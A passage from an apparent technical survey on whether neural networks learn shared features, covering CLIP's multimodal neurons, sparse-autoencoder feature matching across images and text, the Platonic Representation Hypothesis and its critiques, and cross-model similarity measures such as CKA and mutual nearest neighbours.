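This criticism applies most directly to claims about arrangement, including those of Lan and colleagues. They compared SAEs for a trained Pythia-70M with SAEs for a version with random weights and found little similarity. But that doesn't show how similar two untrained models would be, the comparison that gave 0.864. Their scores also concern the directions of selected features, whereas CKA compares whole layers, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined.

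Similarity that exists without training is much less of a problem for the GPT-2 result. The rotated layers in the baseline keep nearly all the similarity that CKA measures, so subtracting the baseline removes it. The problem is greater for the Mamba comparison because its baseline was a random SAE, not an SAE trained on an untrained model. SAEs find single-token features even in models with random weights, and such features are among the closest matches between Pythia and Mamba, so two untrained models might share some of them. The induction circuits don't have this problem, since a model has to learn to continue repeated sequences.

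### Are language models less universal than vision networks?

The published percentages of matching neurons are much lower for language models, but the studies calculated them differently. In the four copies of AlexNet, between 8% and 83% of the neurons in a layer had a match above 0.5, compared with 1% to 5% of neurons in the GPT-2 study. The AlexNet study used the plain correlation with one other copy, while the GPT-2 study subtracted a baseline and averaged over four copies. The AlexNet figures are also for single layers, and the highest is for the first layer, while the GPT-2 figures cover the whole network.

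The architectures also differ, since AlexNet is a convolutional network and GPT-2 is a transformer. The numbers of inputs aren't directly comparable either, because neighbouring positions in a photograph usually look alike, while neighbouring words may have little in common. The Rosetta Neurons search doesn't resolve these problems, since it also compared different architectures.

In a fair experiment, researchers would train several vision transformers and several language transformers with the same depth, width and activation function, changing only the seed within each group. For every neuron, they would search the same number of candidates and subtract the same rotated baseline. They could use one patch per image and one token per document to keep the samples roughly independent. If they reported the full distribution of excess correlations, they wouldn't have to choose a threshold.

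The researchers would then repeat the comparison with SAEs of equal size that reconstruct the activations equally well. Two further measurements would put the results on a common scale. SAEs trained on untrained models would give a floor, and a second SAE on each trained model would give a ceiling. The score for each group would be

$$\frac{\text{match between seeds}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

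For the small Pythia model, a floor of 0.2 would give a score of (0.725 − 0.2)/(0.806 − 0.2), or about 0.87. That floor comes from random SAEs, so the true score could be lower. If vision transformers scored clearly higher than language transformers on both neurons and features, language models would be less universal. If vision transformers scored higher only on neurons, both would be about equally consistent in what they learn, but language models would vary more in how they spread it over their neurons.

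## Do models trained on images and text together share features between them?

Models trained on images and text together share features between the two, but they often represent the same concept with different directions for pictures and for words. The best-known shared features are in CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained to match images with their captions. Some of its neurons respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of that person and images of the person's written name.

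### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder, a transformer that turns a caption into another vector. Training makes the dot product of the two vectors larger for an image and its own caption than for mismatched pairs.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron near the end of the vision side that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". The paper compares it to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs, sketches and the written name of the actor Halle Berry. By contrast, InceptionV1's person detector responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings or text.

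Goh and colleagues studied only the vision side, so the "text" in their results is always a picture of words. A film still, a comic panel and a poster with the hero's name look different but tend to have similar captions, so training pushes the vision side to give them similar vectors. A late neuron could respond to all three by adding up the outputs of earlier detectors for the costume, the drawn figure and the letters, much as InceptionV1 combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. This is an inference from how CLIP was trained, since the neuron's responses don't show how the network computes them.

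Because words and objects activate the same neurons, a written word can override what a picture shows. When Goh and colleagues pasted the word "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified the image as an iPod with 95.5% probability.

The researchers sorted neurons from four CLIP models into families by hand. The families cover regions, people, emotions, religions, personal traits such as age and gender, art styles, image features such as watermarks, holidays, fictional universes, brands, letter patterns such as "-ing", counting, times such as seasons and eras, colours, and a mixed group of abstract concepts. The families are loose, because their members share a kind of subject but are not close variants of one another, as curve detectors are. In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% were interpretable, 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and 6% remained unexplained.

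Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and many also respond to the matching location on an unlabelled world map. Region neurons make up about 4% of all neurons, by a fairly conservative estimate. There are also dozens of emotion neurons, including one for happiness that responds to both smiles and words like "joy". Person neurons respond to a particular person and, more weakly, to people associated with them. Researchers tested the Donald Trump neuron by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that raised its activation by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while photographs of his vice president, Mike Pence, had a weaker effect.

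The families recur across CLIP models more reliably than their individual members do. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every model. Every model also had an Australia neuron, but some had no United Kingdom neuron and seemed to use a Europe neuron instead. A model can still recognize a concept when no neuron for it has been found. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP often recognized photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a direction or something more complex represents the city.

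CLIP's vision side also represents written words partly by their spelling. Goh and colleagues fed it pictures of words and compared the activations to see which words it represents similarly. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French", "Francis" and "Paris". In an older set of word vectors learned from text, the nearest neighbours of "France" were other European countries.

### Counterparts in language models

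"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) compared the features of a one-layer language model with CLIP's neurons. The closest parallel was with CLIP's region neurons, as the language model had features for Australia, Canada, Africa, and Israel and Palestine that predicted place names in those regions where the grammar allowed one. Its person features were much narrower than CLIP's. A typical one either responded to a person's name and predicted suitable next words, or predicted the name itself.

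Researchers have since found many of the missing features in larger language models. The 2024 study that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also found features for famous people that respond to descriptions of them. The one-layer model also had no clear emotion features, but Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This doesn't show that text alone is enough to produce such features in a large model. The one-layer model learned only from text, whereas both Claude models can also process images. The Claude models are also far larger and deeper, and researchers used different methods to study them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers trained their SAE only on text. This is more direct evidence of sharing than CLIP's multimodal neurons provide, because the same feature responded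 to both text tokens and an image.

### The Modality Dominance Score

The two sides of CLIP meet only at the end, in the dot product. This multiplies each coordinate of the image vector by the same coordinate of the caption vector, so each coordinate might represent something that both sides share. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, introduced the Modality Dominance Score to measure whether a coordinate responds more to images or to text. For coordinate *d* and *M* image-caption pairs, the score is

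$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|+|z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

$z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}$ and $z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}$ are the coordinate's values for the image and the caption of pair *i*. If these values are 3 and 1 in one pair and 2 and 2 in another, the score is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625. A coordinate counts as visual if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all coordinates, textual if it is more than one standard deviation below, and shared otherwise.

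One visual coordinate responded to repeated patterns and another to blue, watery scenes. For one textual coordinate, the captions with the highest values described couples hugging and cuddling, while the corresponding images mostly shared the color red.

To test the labels, Yan and colleagues set groups of coordinates to zero and trained simple classifiers on the rest. Removing the visual coordinates lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after removing the same number at random. Removing the textual ones lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% after random removal. Both drops were larger than those from random removal, as expected, but only by one percentage point or less.

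The study doesn't establish how many of CLIP's features are shared. It describes most coordinates as shared, but its removal test lists only 44 shared ones, along with 426 visual and 554 textual. The stated rule could not have produced these counts. If the 554 textual scores were more than one standard deviation below the average, the 426 visual scores would have to average about 1.2 standard deviations above it to balance them. The spread of the scores would then exceed their own standard deviation, which is impossible.

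The score also measures only how strongly a coordinate responds, not what it responds to. A coordinate that responded equally strongly to beaches in images and to questions in captions would count as shared.

### One concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, compared the meanings of features directly. They trained one SAE on a CLIP-like model's image vectors and another on its caption vectors, then ran both SAEs on matching images and captions and paired the features that tended to be active together. If the model represented a concept the same way in images and captions, the paired features would have the same direction.

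The researchers measured the cosine distance between paired features, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their directions. Among pairs with an activation correlation of at least 0.6, the mean distance between an image feature and a text feature was 0.560, an angle of about 64°. For example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a distance of 0.42. For two SAEs trained on the same kind of vector from different random seeds, the mean distance was 0.168 for images and 0.170 for text, or about 34°.

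Pairing features by activation correlation might have matched features with different meanings, so Lee and colleagues also paired them using 65 object categories that people had labelled in the images. For each category, they independently chose the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The mean distance between the paired features was still 0.511.

Some of this distance comes from unstable SAE features. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both features were among the most stable 5% across training runs, the mean distance fell to about 0.27. This is still higher than the same-modality figures, even though those include less stable features. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a distance of about 1, so image and text directions for the same concept are related, but they are usually not identical.

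This creates a problem for SAEs trained on both kinds of vector. Suppose the image and text directions for "baseball" have a cosine of 0.44. An SAE can learn two separate features and reconstruct both directions exactly, but nothing indicates that the features represent the same concept. Or it can learn one feature halfway between the two directions, in which case each direction loses (1 − 0.44)/2, or 28%, of its squared length.

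Some methods add a term to the loss that encourages sharing. The group-sparse loss adds √(*a*² + *b*²) for each feature, where *a* is its activation on the image and *b* its activation on the caption. If both activations are 1, a single shared feature adds 1.41 to the loss, while two separate features add 2 in total. Lee and colleagues instead trained the two SAEs separately, then matched their features one to one to maximize the total correlation. This matching renumbers the text features without changing their directions.

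They compared the methods on CLIP by using the feature activations to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. They also tested how well each method classified ImageNet photographs without training on them:

| Method | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 0.090 |
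| One SAE with the group-sparse loss | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% | 0.105 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% | 0.089 |

Without matching, the separate SAEs scored close to zero. The advantage of matched SAEs over a single SAE depends on the model. With the largest version of OpenCLIP tested, the matched SAEs ranked the right caption first 27.4% of the time, barely more than the single SAE's 26.5%, and their ImageNet accuracy was lower (42.4% against 50.9%).

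The matching paired the right image and text features for only 29 of the 65 labelled categories, though a single SAE represented just 16 with a shared feature. In a separate comparison, rotating all the text features together ranked the right caption first 25.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for one-to-one matching. This suggests that some concepts correspond to different combinations of features in images and text.

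### Language models that take images

These results for CLIP may not carry over to models such as LLaVA, in which a vision encoder converts an image into tokens and a language model processes them together with text. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA 1.5. They asked the model to define a thing, such as a clock, then showed it a photograph of one and asked for a description. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the same features were among the most active 1% both times. However, they recorded the second set of features from the model's written response, so the overlap may only show that two texts about clocks activate similar features.

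*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started from an SAE for a language model and continued training it on a version of the model that also takes images. The features stayed close to the original ones when this training used only text tokens, but their directions in early layers rotated much more when it included image tokens. So image tokens fit the language model's existing features less well than text does, at least in early layers.

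Features that respond to both images and text may also be less clear for images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained a single SAE on the image and text tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored each feature on how similar in meaning the inputs that activated it were. In layer 15, the average score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. They then changed the training so that features would cover whole regions of a picture instead of scattered patches. In layer 5, this raised by 4.3% the proportion of features whose visual and textual explanations matched.

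Even if a feature has the same explanation for images and text, it may not do the same job for both. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that changing features in CLIP's vision encoder changed what LLaVA wrote. This is causal evidence that visual features influence the text, as they must in any model that describes pictures, but it doesn't show that the language model represents the same concepts with the same directions.

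### Eyes, mouths and dogs in text

Some drawings consist entirely of text. ASCII art arranges characters into a picture, and SVG code describes shapes, such as a circle with a given centre and radius. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) examined whether Claude models recognize what such drawings show. They described their results as preliminary and did not report how many features respond to what the drawings show.

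In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature responded to the eyes of a face drawn in ASCII art or SVG code, and to prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers had removed any code comments that might identify the parts. They found similar features for mouths, ears and whole dogs and cats in models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The eye feature depends on context. An "@" on its own did not activate it, but an "@" below the first two lines of a head did. In SVG, a circle for the face was enough context for the feature to activate on the smaller circles inside it. The feature stopped responding when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face in the text, even when the face was otherwise complete.

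The order of the code affects which features respond because the model reads it from beginning to end. In an SVG dog drawn by a person, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded. When Tarng and colleagues put the nose after the eyes, a nose feature responded. In another SVG dog, they moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, and the mouth feature then responded most to the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle. Reordering shapes that don't overlap leaves the picture unchanged, so these features depend on what the model can infer from the preceding code, not just on how the drawing looks.

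The researchers also tested whether such features can change what the model draws. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. They had already found an output feature for saying "smile" using ordinary sentences. Pushing this feature in the negative direction turned the smile into a frown, and pushing it about half as hard made the mouth a straight line. The same feature also produced a frown in ASCII art. A "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature added wrinkles. Output features changed the drawings more effectively than features that respond to a concept in the input.

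The steering results are the strongest evidence that prose and drawings share these features, because steering with a direction found in sentences changed the shape of a mouth in a drawing. Every input was text, so the experiments don't show whether the same features respond to photographs. They also don't show how the model recognizes an eye from coordinates and punctuation, whether it forms anything like an internal picture before it draws, or whether more abstract qualities, such as artistic style, have similar features.

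It is also unclear where the model learned what an eye looks like. Claude models train on both images and text, so it may have learned this from images or from SVG files with labelled parts. Repeating the experiments on a language model trained only on text would help separate these explanations. If that model's eye feature also responded to unlabelled circles in the right place, it would show that a model can learn this without training on images.

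## Do separately trained vision and language models organise concepts alike?

Separately trained vision and language models organise concepts in only partly similar ways. The similarity is strongest for broad distinctions, such as between animals and vehicles, and is far weaker than the similarity between two vision models or two language models. Researchers disagree about how to measure it and whether it increases as models improve.

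### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks increasingly arrive at "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in training data, objective and modality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on them increasingly recover the world behind them.

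Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect separately trained models to develop similar representations. The more tasks a representation must work for, the fewer representations qualify, so general models have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, especially as they grow larger.

They also worked out an idealized case, a world of separate events in which each event has exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose a vision model learns to tell pairs of pictures that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the inner product of its vectors for pictures *a* and *b* becomes, up to a constant,

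$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability of the two occurring together. If each makes up 1% of observations and they form 0.04% of nearby pairs, *K* is log 4, or about 1.39. A language model that learns from the sentences in the same way arrives at the same values, because the sentences occur together exactly as often as the pictures. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar theorem for models that learn by predicting one observation's representation from another's. If both modalities show the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the two models' representations coincide up to a rotation.

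Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may never capture a total solar eclipse. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that such differences in information prevent full convergence at any scale but allow partial alignment.

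### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

To compare the two kinds of model, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each picture, they listed the *k* closest other pictures according to the vision model, and the *k* closest other captions according to the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists:

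$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here is a made-up example with five captioned pictures and two neighbours each:

| Picture | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | wolf, car | wolf, cat | 1 |
| Wolf in snow | dog, lorry | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat on a sofa | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
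| Car on a beach | lorry, dog | lorry, dog | 2 |
| Lorry in snow | car, wolf | car, dog | 1 |

Seven of the ten neighbours match, so the score is 0.7. Two random lists would share *k*/(*n* − 1) of their entries on average, which is 0.5 here, so the score is only 0.2 above chance.

### The original result

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten nearest neighbours, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. They compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA series with vision transformers trained with class labels, with captions, or on images alone. For each pair of models, they scored every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

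The better a language model predicted text, the better its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models. Alignment with DINOv2 also rose with language models' scores on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP, which had learned from captions, aligned more closely than the other vision models, but its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classes. The highest alignment was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

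### Larger collections of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may give a picture the same neighbours because there are few candidates. If only two of the pictures show cars, each is likely to be the other's neighbour in both models. Among millions of pictures, a car's neighbours may be cars in the same pose in the vision model but captions about the same make in the language model.

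Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 pictures but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for vision and language stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size, or 10,000 neighbours among a million pictures. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share coarse structure but organise the details differently.

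Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, so the fall in agreement comes at least partly from comparing the models at a finer scale. This is a fair point about the size of the fall, but it doesn't explain why models of the same modality still agree at that scale.

Missing detail in the captions doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and found little further gain beyond 100 to 250 words. When they compared the order of all distances between photographs, agreement between vision and language models was 51% to 58% of that among vision models. On CKA, which large differences dominate, it was 83% to 92%. Their account fits less well with the result for the order of distances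 within single ImageNet classes, where agreement was 77% to 85% of that among vision models, higher than for the whole collection.

### Correcting for chance

Some similarity measures give high scores even to unrelated models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Chance agreement on CKA rises with the number of dimensions, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models offer more combinations of layers, so the best combination is more likely to score well by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their similarity scores may rise even if they don't organise concepts more alike.

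To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recorded the best score over all layers each time. They took as their threshold τ a level that shuffled scores exceed at most 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.32. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.118, so the large model's advantage disappears.

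Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 pictures. CKA's correlation with the ranking of language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout or even on the distances between neighbours. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle, Plato's student.

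Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which is still coarse structure. They argue that the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that vanished are two views of the same overlap.

Shi and colleagues question the correction. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the layers where it is highest tend to set the threshold, even if the real agreement is in other layers. For the first LLaMA series, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they fixed the layers in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the correction no longer reversed the trend. Global convergence therefore remains an open question. Shuffling also uses unrelated inputs as its baseline rather than untrained models, which can look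 very alike, as Usama and Chang found for language models.

### Shared links but different distances

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA uses all items and depends on how similar they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a difference Gröger and colleagues had attributed to scale comes mostly from distances.

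To separate the two, they used a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or indirectly. For 1,024 items, the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. They tested 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, again 204 pairs, with the same pictures and the same correction for chance. All pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

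They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length. If $\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the lengths in the two models, after rescaling, the weight is

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is now a tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value on average, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Some fall was inevitable, since the weights can only lower the scores. It is more telling that the rise in both scores with model size also flattened.

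The weak point is the minimum spanning tree, which always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The "global" measure used by You and colleagues therefore mostly repeats a local one, which may be why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The remaining links still matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these matches grows with model size. The evidence that exact distances agree poorly doesn't depend on the tree, because it also holds for neighbours.

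### Do better language models still align better?

Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the 2024 study. They fitted a line to predict the older models' alignment with DINOv2 from their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. For the newer models, this line predicted alignment worse than guessing their average alignment every time would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

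Poor captions may hide the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between alignment and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Alignment didn't rise significantly with scores on a mathematics test.

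These findings do not necessarily conflict. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across older and newer models, whereas Koepke and colleagues asked whether the newer models continue the trend among the older ones. Alignment could level off among the best models and still correlate with ability overall.

Even a good caption mentions only some of what a picture shows. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement noise and splits the observed CKA into three factors:

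$$\text{observed CKA}=\text{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{img}}\times A_{\text{txt}}$$

CKA* is the agreement between the two models' average representations of each scene. The *A* factors are at most 1 and measure how reliably a single picture or caption reflects that average. If *A*<sub>img</sub> is 1, a language model with a CKA* of 0.6 and a text reliability of 0.5 scores 0.3. Another with a CKA* of 0.5 and a text reliability of 0.8 scores 0.4, so it wrongly appears more aligned.

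Kutlu compared DINOv2 with 16 language models on 3,200 photographs and 5,000 video clips, each with several captions. In the raw scores, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than every model with 7 billion. In the corrected scores (CKA*), it fell behind the Pythia series on the video clips. Alignment predicted from two captions per clip came within 0.004, on average, of the alignment measured with 6, 12 or 18. The correction can't recover what people consistently leave out of their captions, because CKA* describes the typical caption and not the scene itself.

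Size may also matter less than the training method. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a text model with 109 million parameters, trained to predict representations instead of tokens, scored 0.184 on alignment. Qwen2.5-72B, about 660 times larger, scored 0.154. The small model learned from texts that accompany images on the web, which may explain some of its advantage.

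### Does convergence run towards language?

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, claim that other modalities converge on the structure of language. The measures discussed so far can't test this because they give the same result whichever model comes first, so Zhang and colleagues used a two-step search. They took a caption, found its ten nearest captions, and checked whether the first caption's picture was among the pictures nearest to those ten captions' pictures. They also ran the search the other way, from pictures to captions.

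Across 22 vision models and 29 language models, the search succeeded 57.7% of the time when it started with captions and 56.6% when it started with pictures. Starting with captions did better in 530 of the 638 pairs of models. Models of three-dimensional shapes showed a larger gap in favour of language, of three percentage points.

The gap in the success rate did not depend on model size, so there is no sign that vision models come closer to language as they grow. Zhang and colleagues also showed with artificial data that a difference in how tightly the two models pack their items together can produce such a gap by itself. The result may therefore show only that language models cluster captions more tightly than vision models cluster pictures.

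### Which layers and content align best

Alignment is strongest in the middle and later layers. In Herbst and colleagues' comparison of DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B, the best match was between layers 21 and 30, with a score of 0.143 on the Wikipedia pictures. The final layers were never the best match. Two vision models compared with each other scored 0.538 on the same pictures, and two language models scored about 0.5. Most of the agreement between vision and language lay in about 100 dimensions, although the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

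He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, examined what kind of content the models share. They trained linear maps to predict a vision model's activations from a language model's, and the reverse, for 1,000 captioned photographs. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15° did not noticeably worsen the predictions. Removing the background did, and removing the objects worsened them further.

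Changing the captions impaired prediction in only one direction. Keeping only the nouns made it harder to predict the language model's activations from the vision model's, and scrambling the word order made it much harder. Neither change made it harder to predict the vision model's activations from the language model's. This suggests that the shared content has more to do with what is in a scene than with how a sentence describes it. Averaging the language model's activations over several captions of the same picture improved the predictions up to about ten captions, as expected if single captions are noisy.

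### Why alignment doesn't show shared features

Rotating a model's activation space changes what its neurons respond to, but not the nearest-neighbour score or CKA. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) notes that alignment methods generally allow such changes, while methods that learn dictionaries of features instead assume that concepts are sparse.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related philosophical objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state that responds to dogs also responds to the patterns of light that dogs produce, and perhaps to a horse in poor light. Agreement between two models can't show which of these the state represents. They argue that finding out requires studying how the state affects the rest of the network.

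A rotation at least preserves the directions, even if no neuron lies along them any more. But two models can have the same nearest neighbours without having the same directions. Suppose each model has two neurons. One responds to animals in both models, while the other responds to large things in model A and to fast things in model B:

| Item | Model A (animal, large) | Model B (animal, fast) |
|---|---|---|
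| Tortoise | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Cheetah | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Sports car | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Lorry | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

In both models, the tortoise and the cheetah are nearest neighbours, and so are the sports car and the lorry, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with one neighbour per item is 1. CKA is 0.9999 because the difference between animals and vehicles is much larger than any other. Yet the models share only the animal feature. The "large" and "fast" neurons have a correlation of zero, and no direction in model B separates large things from small ones, because the cheetah and the lorry have the same average there, (5, 0.5), as the tortoise and the sports car.

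The reverse can also happen. Multiplying the "large" neuron in model A by 20 leaves the model with the same two features, but the tortoise is now closest to the sports car and the cheetah to the lorry. The mutual nearest-neighbour score between the rescaled model and the original is 0.

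## Can single features be matched between a vision model and a language model?

Researchers have matched some single features between vision and language models, mostly features for objects, animals and kinds of scene. Most of the matches are loose, and many involve a vision model trained on captions or a method that favours shared features.

### Pairing pictures with captions

Because vision models and language models share no input, researchers usually correlate their features over pictures paired with captions. The result depends on what the captions mention. If 20 of 100 photographs show a dog but only 12 of their captions mention it, and each model has a perfect dog detector that always fires equally strongly, the two detectors have a correlation of 0.74 instead of 1. Captions can also create false matches. If 10 photographs show skis and 18 captions mention snow, including the captions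 of those 10, a ski feature and a snow feature have a correlation of 0.71, almost as high as that of the two dog detectors.

Some features are nearly impossible to compare using pictures and their captions. A curve detector has a value at every position in a picture, but the comparison needs one value per picture because a caption describes the whole picture. Most photographs contain curves at many angles, and few captions mention them. A language feature that responds to "a" or "the" is hard to match because most captions contain those words whatever the picture shows. Koepke and colleagues also point out that one picture can fit many captions and one caption can fit many pictures.

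Matching without paired examples rarely works. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match items using only the overall distribution of activations in each model. This succeeded on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, but failed on four other collections of photographs, sounds and medical images. The directions the two models shared often explained too little of the variance for the method to find them. In CT scans, for example, they explained 0.5% to 10.5% of the variance in the image activations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* also reports that methods without pairs failed to match individual items in real models, although pairing 1% of the data was enough.

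The number of pairs also limits which shared directions researchers can detect. If they keep *d* dimensions of each model's activations, a shared direction with a squared correlation of *r* stands out from noise only when the number of pairs exceeds

$$n^*=d\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

With 64 dimensions, a correlation of 0.87 requires about 150 pairs, and a correlation of 0.2 requires more than 1,600.

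### A matching score for 21 encoders

In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) compared 21 encoders, including text encoders such as BERT, vision encoders trained without text such as DINOv2, and the image and text encoders of CLIP and similar models. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the encoders' layers and recorded one value per feature for each picture or caption.

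For each feature *i* in model A, they found the highest correlation $\rho_i^{A\to B}$ with any feature in model B. They then averaged these correlations, giving each feature a weight $S_i$ equal to its total activation over the dataset:

$$\text{score}(A\to B)=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i^{A\to B}}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Suppose one feature has a total activation of 900 and a best match of 0.6, and another has a total activation of 100 and a best match of 0.1. The score weighted by activation is 0.55, while the plain average is 0.35. The score also depends on which model comes first, because several features in A may have the same best match in B, leaving other features in B without a good match.

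The average scores for the large encoders were:

| Layers and dataset | Image to image | Image to text | Text to image | Text to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, COCO | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| Last layer, COCO | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| Last layer, web images | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| Last layer, flowers | 0.377 | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.281 |

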